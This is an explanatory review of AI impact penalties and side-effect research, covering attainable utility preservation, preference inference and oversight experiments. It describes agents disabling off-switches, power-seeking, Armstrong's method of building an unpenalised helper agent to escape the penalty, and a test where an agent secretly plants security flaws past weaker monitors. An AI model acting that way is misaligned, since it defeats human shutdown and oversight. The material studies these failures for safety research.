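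Krakovna suggested in a comment that designers could lower the weight of the whole penalty when the task is urgent, such as when there is a fire on the far side of the pool. They could also put weights on particular states, perhaps by inferring people's preferences from the condition in which the robot finds the world. She added that an impact measure may use information about values as long as it doesn't need a full account of them, and Armstrong said they were then in full agreement. Turner did not fully agree, because attainable utility preservation is meant to stop an AI from taking power away from people, not to work out which changes they would mind.

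### Asking which features may change

The user can supply some of the missing information. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) divide the features in a robot's model into free features, which the robot may change; locked features, which it may not; and unknown features. The robot treats an unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise. This is safe but can make the robot very inefficient, so it asks the user questions. The research problem is to keep the number of questions small.

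In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. It doesn't know whether it may dirty a carpet, move any of three boxes, or open or close any of three doors. The algorithm works out the best plan for different combinations of permissions and records which of these unknown features each plan would change. The best plans change only the carpet, two of the boxes and one door, so the robot has no reason to ask about the other three features.

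If the robot may ask about only a few features, it picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much better it could have done by asking something else. Suppose it may ask about one feature, and the safe route takes 10 minutes, a route over the carpet takes 2, and a route through a closed door takes 3. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off-limits and the door was allowed, so it takes 10 minutes instead of 3, a regret of 7. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is off-limits and the carpet was allowed, so it takes 10 minutes instead of 2, a regret of 8, which means it should ask about the carpet.

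Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets and one round of questions. Their method always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, in much less time. It also beat a greedy method, which builds the question up step by step. The margin was widest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four. The trials tested the choice of questions and involved no human users. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, deals with a robot that doesn't know of any safe plan. The robot asks about side effects until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, and it tries to ask about as few as possible.

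The guarantee covers only features in the robot's model. Zhang and colleagues mention a cat that gets out when a robot leaves doors open. If the model has doors but no cat, the robot can only ask whether it may leave the doors open, and the user may say yes without thinking of the cat.

### Inferring the list from how people left the world

People rarely think to mention a preference that their surroundings already satisfy. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) treat those surroundings as evidence of such preferences. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a room where someone has been walking, that person probably took care not to break it.

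Their algorithm assumes that a person, Alice, acted for T steps before the robot arrived, and that the robot sees only the final state s₀. Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights θ, and she tends to choose better actions without always choosing the best. For any θ, the robot can calculate

p(s₀ given θ) = the sum, over all histories that end in s₀, of p(history given θ)

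The AI searches for the weights θ that make the state s₀ most probable, taking into account a prior guess about those weights. It then adds the inferred reward to the reward in its instructions and plans to maximize the sum.

Shah and colleagues compared this with three alternatives in small gridworlds. The table shows whether the robot did what Alice really wanted. "Partly" means that it succeeded only if the penalty had a small weight.

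| Environment | Instructions only | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest path | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to harvest, no instructions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, full instructions | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, instructions omit the train | No | No | No | Yes |
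| Vase far from Alice's path | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the toy train test, the robot that was penalized for every changed feature broke the train at once to keep the train's position the same. The battery test shows why inferring what Alice wants can do better than penalizing all change. One of two batteries was gone and the train was running, so the robot making the inference concluded that Alice wanted the train to run and didn't mind using up batteries. Both penalties treated using a battery as damage.

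The method failed on the last test because Alice would never have gone near that vase, so the unbroken vase was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. When the researchers withheld Alice's starting point, the robot had to consider histories in which she might have broken the vase, and it avoided the vase.

They also point out a gap that could matter more for capable systems. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but the algorithm would not infer this, because human actions didn't put the oxygen there. It would also miss other important features of the world that nobody has had to look after.

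The algorithm also needs handwritten features and a known model of how the environment works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned components. The new algorithm could reproduce a particular skill from a single state in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. This is a much harder setting than a gridworld, but copying a skill is a different test from avoiding side effects.

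### What happens to the features left off

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that an AI can make features left out of its goal much worse, rather than leaving them unchanged. In the paper's model, people care about L features and always prefer more of each. The features share limited resources, so past some point one can rise only if another falls. The AI's goal increases with each feature it includes, but it includes fewer than L. If the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise the AI could lower an omitted feature further and use the freed resources to raise an included one.

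This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which people's utility eventually falls below any given level. At least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough, and for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. It is sufficient that utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each feature, that each unit increase in a feature uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and that the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as a feature grows.

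A farm with two features meets these conditions. Let h be the harvest and q the soil quality, both measured from today's level. The farm has some slack, so the limit is h + q ≤ 2. The owner's utility is (1 − 2^−h) + (1 − 2^−q), and the AI's goal is h alone.

| Harvest h | Soil q | Utility from harvest | Utility from soil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
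| 3 | −1 | 0.875 | −1 | −0.125 |
| 5 | −3 | 0.969 | −7 | −6.031 |
| 10 | −8 | 0.999 | −255 | −254.001 |

At first the AI uses up the slack and the owner gains. After that, each extra unit of harvest is worth less than the one before and does more damage to the soil. If the soil could not fall below −1, the owner would end up only slightly worse off than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see impact penalties as a possible solution. If the AI has to keep every omitted feature at its present value, any improvement on a suitably chosen goal also makes people better off. In the farm example, the AI stops at h = 2 and q = 0, where utility is 0.75. This is better than today but below the maximum of 1. They warn that it is hard to make a robot leave a large set of features unchanged when nobody has fully identified them.

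The theorems do not strictly apply to a penalty with an incomplete list, because they require a goal that rises with every listed feature, whereas a penalty discourages changes in both directions. But their reasoning still applies to any feature missing from both the task score and the penalty. Protecting some features can lead the AI to exploit the others more. For example, if the farm's shared resources also include water in a nearby river, and the penalty covers changes to the soil but not to the river, the AI can no longer deplete the soil to get a bigger harvest, so it takes the water.

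Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal has two defences against this. The first is the ceiling on the task score. If the score stops rising at h = 2, the AI has no reason to drain the river, though this defence is weaker if the AI can always make success a little more certain by using more resources. The second is the length of the list, which protects omitted features to the extent that they are tied to listed ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof assumes that the AI can lower an omitted feature without disturbing the listed ones. But draining a river would probably also affect fish, crops downstream and the local humidity, and a list of billions of variables is likely to include some of these.

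Even a complete list of features is not enough if the AI trades them off at the wrong rates. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study an AI whose goal rises with every feature people care about but may weight those features differently than people do. They consider the states in which no feature can improve without another getting worse. If the features have a limited range and people would hate one of these states, then some goal of this kind leads a powerful optimiser to it. Their example is a restaurant AI whose goal includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but which sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Cross and colleagues say that their theorem shows such goals exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. A penalty also weights its features against each other, so an AI will do its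 damage wherever the designers have penalised damage too lightly.

Other recent results differ on how much harm an omission does. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) considers language models trained on a reward with a missing part, and proves only that the best behaviour for the incomplete reward is worse than the best behaviour for the full one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that when a very capable agent maximises a proxy reward, the result is catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also proves that, for any amount of information, maximising some proxy improves on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Both results concern goals rather than lists of features, but they suggest that a list long enough for a weak AI may be far too short for a strong one.

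## Using randomly chosen goals as the reference set

Every way of listing features needs information about what people care about, whether it comes from a designer, a user or the condition of a room. Turner's attainable utility preservation (AUP) is the most developed attempt to do without that information. AUP penalizes an AI for changing its ability to pursue a range of other goals while it completes its task. The designer can choose those goals at random. If AUP works as intended, the AI also keeps its ability to pursue what people want, even though nobody put that goal in the set.

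### Why random goals might be enough

Correcting a factory robot's badly specified goal does little good if the robot has already wrecked the machines. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that this kind of damage obstructs very many goals at once, probably including the correct one. A broken machine hinders every goal that involves the widgets it made, and spilled paint hinders every goal that involves a clean floor. Turner told AXRP in 2021 that an AI built this way could be more or less unaware of the true human goal and still end up well placed to pursue it.

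A random sample of goals can work like a random sample of voters in a poll. It doesn't need to include any particular goal, as long as changes in the sample reflect changes in the full set of goals.

There is also reason to expect a random sample of goals to reveal an AI's attempts to gain power. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that in a range of environments, most reward functions (utility functions that assign points at each step) have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. An AI that makes itself impossible to switch off therefore becomes better able to achieve most goals, including most of those in a random sample.

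### The 2018 version

Turner's 2018 proposal uses every computable utility function with values between 0 and 1. The functions score what the AI does and observes after it has finished its plan, and they all give 0 once someone has switched it off. For a function u, let Q_u(a) be the expected value of u if the AI takes action a and then does whatever is best for u over a fixed number of steps. This is the attainable utility of u. The penalty for the action is

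Penalty(a) = the sum, over all u, of 2^(−length of u) × | Q_u(a) − Q_u(nothing) |

The AI simulates doing nothing for the rest of its plan before it makes this comparison, so the penalty includes delayed effects.

The sum has no natural scale, so Turner proposes a reference action: running a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The penalty for doing this is one unit of impact. The designer gives the AI a budget of N units, and the AI scores a plan by

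score = task utility − (the sum of the plan's penalties) / (N × one unit)

The task utility never exceeds 1 and doing nothing incurs no penalty, so the AI never takes an action with a penalty above N units. The designer can start with a small N and raise it until the AI becomes useful.

Gains count as well as losses, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula. Turner illustrates the reason with an AI that can stand on any of three squares and has three auxiliary goals, one for each square. It believes there is a 95% chance that a person is about to switch it off. If it is switched off, it can no longer achieve any of the goals. If it disables the switch first, it can fully achieve any of them. Disabling the switch therefore raises each attainable utility by 0.95 on average, so the penalty is 0.95, whereas it would be zero if only losses counted. With a unit of 0.5 and a budget of one unit,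 the AI loses 1.9 points, which is more than it can gain from any task.

### The yellow light and the war again

Nobody can compute a sum over all computable functions, but a small model shows what changes when a penalty measures attainable utility. Suppose the world has six possible states. In five of them a light is off, green, red, blue or yellow, and the AI can switch freely among these. The sixth is nuclear war, which the AI can start but never end. As before, each utility function gives every state a random value between 0 and 1.

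With the light off, an AI pursuing one of these functions can reach all six states and would pick the best. Six random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into seven gaps of equal average length, so the best state has an average value of 6/7. With the yellow light on, the AI can still reach all six states, so the best attainable value does not change for any function and the penalty is zero. After the war, the AI can reach only one state, which has an average value of 1/2, so the penalty is 6/7 − 1/2 = 5/14, or about 0.36.

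When the penalty measured how well each function was satisfied, the same random values gave 1/3 for both events. The strongest point in AUP's favour is that attainable utility distinguishes the two events without any information about human values.

The result depends on what the AI can do afterwards. If an action cuts the number of states within reach from n to k, the same reasoning gives a penalty of

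1/(k + 1) − 1/(n + 1)

Suppose the yellow bulb sticks, so that once the AI switches it on, it can never change the light again. Or suppose the AI is in a bunker and can keep switching its lights after a war. The model then needs ten states, one for each light setting in peace and one for each in war.

| Assumptions | Penalty for the yellow light | Penalty for the war |
|---|---|---|
| Lights switch freely, war ends all options | 0 | 5/14 (0.36) |
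| Yellow bulb sticks, war ends all options | 4/21 (0.19) | 5/14 (0.36) |
| Lights switch freely, AI's controls survive the war | 0 | 5/66 (0.08) |
| Yellow bulb sticks, AI's controls survive the war | 8/33 (0.24) | 5/66 (0.08) |
| As above, but the model records only the lights | 1/3 (0.33) | 0 |

In the fourth row, a jammed light bulb has more than three times the penalty of a nuclear war. In the last row, the war has no penalty, as under U_y.

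The war's large penalty in the first row also depends on treating war as a single state. If the model distinguished 1,000 ruined worlds and the AI could move among them, n would be 1,005, k would be 1,000, and the penalty would fall to about 0.000005, because nearly every random function would give at least one ruined world a value close to 1. Discounting changes these figures because the time the AI needs to reach its favourite state then matters, but the penalty still depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states.

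### Tests in small worlds

The version in *Conservative Agency* replaces the infinite set with a short list of auxiliary reward functions. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the AI could earn on the i-th function by taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The AI then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × [ the sum of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing) | ] / [ the sum of Q_i(s, nothing) ]

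where R is the task reward and λ is the penalty's weight, which Armstrong and Levinstein call μ. Dividing by the second sum means that the designer doesn't need a paperclip device.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points if it caused a particular side effect, but it never observed the penalty. The highest possible score was therefore usually 1, and completing the task while causing the side effect scored −1. In the off-switch world, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so its best option was to accept shutdown and score 0.

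The penalty used 30 reward functions, each giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. Over 6,000 episodes, the agent learned how well it could do on each function. The full version also used a perfect model of the world to look nine steps ahead. The researchers then changed one design choice at a time. The table shows which versions achieved the best outcome.

| Version | Doesn't wedge a crate in a corner | Doesn't bump into a person | Accepts shutdown | Doesn't put a rescued vase back on the belt | Doesn't block a pallet meant for a person |
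|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP that looks one step ahead | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP that penalises only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

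The one-step version failed the shutdown test because it compared disabling the switch immediately with doing nothing for one step, rather than with being shut down. The agent had two steps in which to disable the switch, so it could do nothing on the first and still disable it on the second. Waiting therefore barely reduced how well the agent could do on each auxiliary goal. For a goal that gives 1 point per step for being switched on, the penalty for disabling the switch was 1. With a discount factor of 0.996, a comparison with being shut down would have made the penalty 250.

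In the crate world, five random functions were enough, which is good evidence for the sampling argument, at least in worlds with a few dozen states. If the ability to achieve one goal had little to do with the ability to achieve another, a designer would expect to need an enormous number of random functions before one happened to resemble the true goal.

This result is weaker evidence that random goals make a particularly good reference set. All the AUP versions in the table used random goals, and most failed at least one test. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability, whose reference set has one function for each state, would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalized gains. In worlds this small, the baseline and the treatment of gains seem to matter more than the choice of goals.

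### Tests in a larger world

SafeLife is a harder test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid creating and destroying cells, and a small disturbance can spread far. Wainwright and Eckersley, who introduced the test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), wrote that AUP needed more research before anyone could apply it to large, changing worlds.

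*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary reward in the SafeLife environment. SafeLife has billions of states, and an agent could not learn to pursue a reward that gave each of them an unrelated random number. Instead, the agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to obtain this reward, and the remaining 3.9 million steps on its real task with the penalty in place.

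The agent's task was either to build patterns of grey cells in marked areas or to remove red cells. It was judged on its task reward, which ignored the green cells, and on a side-effect score, which measured how much the green cells' final positions differed from where they would have been without the agent. A score of zero was perfect, and disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

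| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty reduced side effects substantially, even though it contained no instruction to protect green cells. Avoiding side effects did not hurt performance in three of the four tasks, although Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that it must. The size of the reduction is less certain. In a separate series of runs on the first task, AUP with the same settings earned 98% of the reward and caused just over half the side effects, and the results varied with the randomly generated levels.

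AUP also did better than a simple rule that penalised every changed cell, though not on every measure. The simple rule protected green cells better in two of the tasks where nothing else was moving, but it earned less reward. When new cells kept appearing, it usually earned none. AUP has an advantage here because it penalises changes that the agent can undo only lightly. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from one state to another and back in a single step each way, its attainable reward on any function with values from 0 to 1 differs by at most 1 between the two states. For comparison, the maximum total reward on such a function is about 33 with the discount factor used in SafeLife.

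Other results fit the sampling argument less well. When the researchers tried a more arbitrary auxiliary reward, a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image, side effects fell by 48% in the task with new cells but only slightly in the others. A larger sample of goals should also be more reliable, and it was in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one. This surprised the researchers, who don't have a confirmed explanation, though rewards based on more detailed summaries of the image were harder to learn. The reward that worked best was only loosely random, since the network had learned it from what varies in that world.

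### Whose abilities the penalty protects

AUP measures what the AI can do, and Turner's 2018 proposal explicitly treats this as a stand-in for what people can do. The two often change together, as when a factory fire leaves both the robot and its owners with fewer options. But an AI that changes one digit in a patient's prescription can still do everything it could do before, and the AI in the bunker loses few options in a war that kills everyone else.

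Using people's abilities directly would create a different problem. Shah pointed out that an AI penalised for changing what people can achieve would never help anyone, because helping people changes what they can achieve.

Turner replied that people's disapproval also affects the AI's abilities. People who dislike what an AI is doing may switch it off, which would reduce its attainable utility to zero for every function. An action that makes shutdown more likely therefore carries a penalty, so the AI has a reason to avoid anything its owners would object to. But this works only for harms that people would discover, and Turner acknowledged that such an AI might still do small bad things if it was practically certain that nobody would find out. The argument also makes AUP less independent of human values. Shah said that if the effect of approval were strong, AUP would be a way of learning values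 and no longer an impact measure in the original sense.

The case for AUP is strongest when an AI might take over the world, because the AI's own power is then arguably the right thing to measure.

### Values in the states, actions and baseline

Random numbers contain no information about values, but the designer chooses the states they are assigned to. The states in the gridworlds recorded the crate, the person and the vase but not the air, so Armstrong's point about vases and air currents applies to random goals too. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Krakovna how deliberately steering a hurricane into an important city differs from other effects on the weather, except that people care about one more than the other. A designer who includes "city destroyed" as a state has already made that distinction before drawing any random numbers.

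Armstrong had a similar worry: he feared that a rich set of goals would make an AI do nothing. Turner replied by suggesting utility functions defined over what the AI observes, such as weighted sums of the pixels in its camera. A designer could specify these without describing the world. But an AI whose goals are all about pixels loses nothing from events outside the camera's view unless they affect its ability to control what it sees.

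The baseline also contains assumptions about what people have arranged. As Turner explains, comparing with the starting state assumes that the world begins in a condition that suits the correct goal. Comparing with a world where the AI never acted assumes that the processes under way at the start suit that goal. The stepwise baseline assumes that processes in the world keep adjusting to what the AI does, as people would. Someone also has to define "doing nothing", which is easy for a robot standing in a room but harder for a self-driving car on a motorway, which will crash if it does nothing.

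A designer doesn't need a full account of human values to make these choices, and might make them all sensibly without thinking about ethics. But the success of random goals in a well-chosen model is little evidence of how they would do in a badly chosen one.

### Building a helper

Armstrong raised a different kind of objection, that the AI can escape the penalty by building another agent. The penalty depends on how well this AI could pursue the auxiliary goals with its own best policy, not on what other machines can do. He worked through the objection in a gridworld, and later in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

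In Armstrong's example, an AI earns 1 point for pressing a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Teleporters line the corridor, and an AI that reaches one can then go anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that the AI can reach only by teleporting. Suppose this goal is worth 100 points, multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay. The attainable reward is 72.9 when the AI is two moves from a teleporter and 81 when it is one move away. Stepping closer therefore changes the attainable reward by 8.1, far more than the blue button is worth. The AI zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter, and presses the blue button without gaining power, so the penalty works in this case.

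Now suppose there are spare parts nearby. The AI builds a second robot while staying two moves from a teleporter, so its attainable reward never changes. It programs the robot to press the blue button, then does nothing forever, which has no penalty. The second robot has no penalty of its own, so it goes straight to a teleporter and presses the button. The first AI has now created a very powerful machine without incurring any penalty.

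A helper that obeyed the AI would make the AI better at the auxiliary goal, which would count as a gain. The AI therefore has to build a helper that will not serve that goal, or one that cancels out any change in the AI's abilities. Armstrong argues that a powerful helper could easily cancel out the change, for example by dismantling the AI while staying committed to pursuing the auxiliary goal if the AI ever asked.

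Turner responded by dropping the auxiliary goals and using the AI's own task as the only member of the reference set. The AI builds the helper to do better at its task, so the penalty should reflect that gain in ability. Armstrong used another commenter's observation to get around this as well. The AI programs the helper to keep both itself and the AI idle for one turn if the helper is finished on time, but to start at once if it is finished a turn late. At each step the AI can then expect the same result from building as from pausing, so building has no penalty. Turner accepted that the problem had survived every improvement so far, and took this as some, but not strong, evidence that it was hard.

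A better reference set does not obviously solve this problem, which comes from measuring the AI's power by what that one AI can do. The AI can manipulate its own abilities whatever the goals are. According to Turner, the main open challenge in impact measurement is that the AI can make a formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual power. The 2022 thesis says that it offers no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking. The experiments provide no evidence on this problem, because none of their agents could build another agent.

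### Shah's dilemma

Even without helpers, a penalty has to permit useful plans and forbid catastrophic ones. Shah argued in reply to the 2018 proposal that it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful things. A flat penalty of 1.01 for every action except doing nothing would achieve the first two, but the AI would never do anything. Shah noted that this penalty would still meet nearly all the requirements Turner had listed for an impact measure.

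Shah gave the example of asking an AI to design a robot that cares for the elderly. The design would have large effects, and it might teach people things that help them build a dangerous AI. A penalty strict enough to rule out plans with consequences like that would probably rule out the design too, and Shah suspects that a penalty loose enough to allow the design would also allow some catastrophic plan. Shah offered this as a weak claim about an example, and agreed that nobody had proved the general dilemma.

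Turner objected that people had made similar claims about other problems with impact measures, and that AUP had then solved several of those problems. Turner had focused on preventing harm and had barely tried to make the penalty less strict. Shah answered that the argument was still strong enough that any new proposal should explain why it doesn't apply.

Turner later stated a condition under which it would not. Suppose every catastrophic plan has a penalty at least ten times that of the most disruptive plan the designers want. The designers can then start with a very large λ and lower it gradually, and the AI will do something useful long before a catastrophe becomes worthwhile. The experiments are compatible with this. In the gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and so any chance of pursuing the auxiliary goals. In SafeLife,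 agents with a large enough λ stopped moving. In both cases, a smaller λ gave useful and fairly careful behaviour.

But the method is only safe if a catastrophe gets a larger penalty than the action the designer wants. In the fourth row of the light-bulb table, starting a war gets a smaller penalty than switching on the yellow light. If the task is worth 1 point and the AI subtracts λ times the penalty, starting a war becomes worthwhile once λ falls below 13.2, while switching on the light becomes worthwhile only below 4.1. If a designer gradually lowered λ until the light came on, the AI would start a war first. Choosing goals at random doesn't guarantee that the penalties will be in the right order, so the designer has to know in advance which of the AI's options a catastrophe would remove.

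### From random goals to chosen judges

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the structure of AUP but replace the auxiliary goals with arbitrary scoring functions. "Scalable oversight" means using weaker but trusted systems to supervise a stronger one. In their method, each overseer gives every proposed action a score, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores of a cautious default action:

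Δ(a) = the sum, over all overseers, of | score of a − score of the default |

The AI picks the action with the highest value of its own utility minus λΔ. The other change is that λ adjusts itself. After each action the system observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing bad happened, and updates

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of bad outcomes the user will tolerate, and η sets how fast λ adjusts. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel one bad outcome. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up no higher than α, whatever situations the AI meets. The proof assumes that the default action is always safe, that the system sees each loss, and that every other action differs from the default in at least one overseer's score.

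The main test used 300 real software bugs. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three fixes for each bug, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough fix. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each fix in ten separate calls, along with a few files from the project. The default was the fix made with the least effort.

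| Rule for choosing a fix | Sabotaged fixes accepted | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Overman and Bayati also compared the method with ordinary AUP in a gridworld where the number of animals in the agent's way changed with the seasons, so no single λ suited both summer and winter. When both agents harmed animals on about 22.5% of steps, the one with the adjustable penalty earned a reward of 70 and the one with the fixed penalty earned 62.

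In a second test, with GPT-5.4 models and a sabotage target of 5%, a single overseer kept sabotage at 7.1% and ten overseers kept it at 4.7%. The guarantee holds for almost any scoring functions because it comes from the observed losses and the safe default, so the choice of reference set may matter little. Someone still has to decide what counts as a loss, so the loss function depends on the kind of human judgement that AUP left out of its reference set.

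The set still determines how useful the AI can be. Overman and Bayati show that it is enough for λ to reach B/κ, where B is the most that any action can gain over the default and κ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. Suppose B is 1. If the overseers give every harmful action a penalty of at least 2, a λ of 0.5 is enough. If they give one harmful action a penalty of only 0.01, λ may have to rise to 100, and a harmless action with a penalty of 0.5 then loses 50 points. The AI would then choose the default almost every time. Random scores would presumably often have this effect, because they don't tend to penalize harmful actions more than harmless ones.

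The experiments therefore did not use random scores. The software reviewers had instructions to look for suspicious or dangerous code, and in a test with text adventure games, five overseers judged harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Overman and Bayati get a usable penalty by choosing functions that reflect what people care about, and AUP's random goals were supposed to make that choice unnecessary. They also warn that the method does not suit extremely rare catastrophes. The controller becomes more cautious only after it has seen a loss, which would be too late if the loss were a nuclear war.

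## Defining a partial preference and eliciting it from a person

A designer who wants a reference set to reflect what people care about, as Overman and Bayati's overseers did, first has to find out what people prefer. Armstrong looks at the comparisons people make in their heads rather than at what they do, because a mathematical result shows that behaviour reveals little about preferences.

### Why behaviour is not enough

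Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a reward function from behaviour. Most methods, such as Shah and colleagues' inference from the state of a room, assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes, but people also make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an AI could learn if it did not know how rational a person was.

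They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy π, which is a choice of action for every situation, so π = p(R). All the person's skill and bias is in p. Even if an AI has watched the person long enough to know π exactly, it still has to infer p and R from π. Every R fits, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π.

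Choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. Suppose a woman always walks home the long way instead of cutting through a dark alley.

| Reading | What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not to be mugged | Fairly sensibly, with some biases |
| Opposite | To be mugged | Reverses her goal, then plans as in the ordinary reading |
| Empty | Nothing | Follows the same policy whatever her goal is |
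| Literal | To take exactly the actions she takes | Takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward |

All four readings predict the same walk. The opposite reading differs from the ordinary one by two minus signs, so it is about equally simple. The empty and literal readings are close to the simplest possible, because any reading must contain enough information to produce her policy and these contain almost nothing else. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short. They argue, but do not prove, that the ordinary reading is more complex than the empty and literal ones, because it must specify the exact size of each of her biases.

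The AI already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would not help. A wrong guess can also lead to high regret. Whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function that is compatible with her behaviour.

Some wrong readings would do more harm than others in a reference set. The opposite reading does no damage, because Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty counts gains and losses alike, so a function and its negative give the same penalty. The empty reading gives a function that never changes, so it registers none of the AI's effects. The literal reading is nearly as useless, because the woman always does what she does, and the function therefore stays at its maximum even if the AI fills the long route with muggers.

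People interpret each other's behaviour all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and an AI would need some too. Armstrong adopts the assumption that a preference is a comparison inside a person's mental model. The woman pictures the alley, imagines a mugging and compares it with a longer walk. The four readings describe different thoughts, so evidence about her thinking could separate them even though her route cannot. This assumption implies that two people who behave identically could still want different things. Armstrong acknowledges that nothing in nature compels this choice of assumption.

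### Foreground and background

*Partial preferences and models* gives the first formal definition. It splits the description of a world into foreground variables Y, which the person is thinking about, and background variables Z, which are everything else. A partial preference consists of two foreground values, y+ and y−, and the judgement that

(y+, z) is better than (y−, z), for every z in Z

Armstrong's example is deciding whether to walk or run home. The foreground might include tiredness, future health and how running looks to passers-by, or it might be a single variable, such as whether a monster is chasing him. The background includes Sweden's GDP, the distance from Earth to the Voyager 2 probe and the number of deaths from malaria.

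The preference compares only worlds with the same background z, so it leaves most pairs of worlds unranked. With two foreground values and 1,000 possible backgrounds, there are 2,000 worlds and 1,999,000 pairs, and the preference ranks only 1,000 of them.

Z also contains only backgrounds in their usual range. Armstrong might well change his pace if Sweden's GDP fell to zero or Voyager 2 was about to land on him. But he doesn't need to know the actual values. Someone who thinks malaria kills thousands of people a year can make the same decision about running as someone who thinks it kills millions. Armstrong concedes that people's sense of the usual range is implicit, incomplete and often wrong.

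### A dislike of yellow lights

The usual-range condition sensibly handles someone who really dislikes yellow lights. In their mental model, y+ is a room without a yellow light, y− is a room with one, and the background is an ordinary day. The partial preference therefore ranks a peaceful day without the light above a peaceful day with it. U_y agrees, but it also ranks a nuclear war without the light above a peaceful day with it. The partial preference does not, because the two worlds have different backgrounds and a war is outside the usual range.

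A designer can therefore take the dislike into account without accepting the absurd ranking. But the preference leaves the war unranked, so if the reference set contained nothing else, an AI could start a war without a penalty. The set also needs a preference that counts against the war.

The definition itself also doesn't forbid U_y's ranking. If a person pictured a yellow light and a nuclear war together and preferred the war, that would be a partial preference with both events in the foreground. This ranking stays out of the set because hardly anyone thinks this way.

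The condition matters even more when the background can reverse the preference. Suppose the yellow light is a warning lamp for gas leaks. Its owner prefers it off when there is no leak. An AI that extended this preference to every background would keep the lamp off during a leak, when the owner would want it on.

### Preferences with more than two levels

The first definition compares only two foreground values, so it cannot express preferences that rank a whole series of worlds, such as "the more people smile, the better" or "n + 1 people is better than n".

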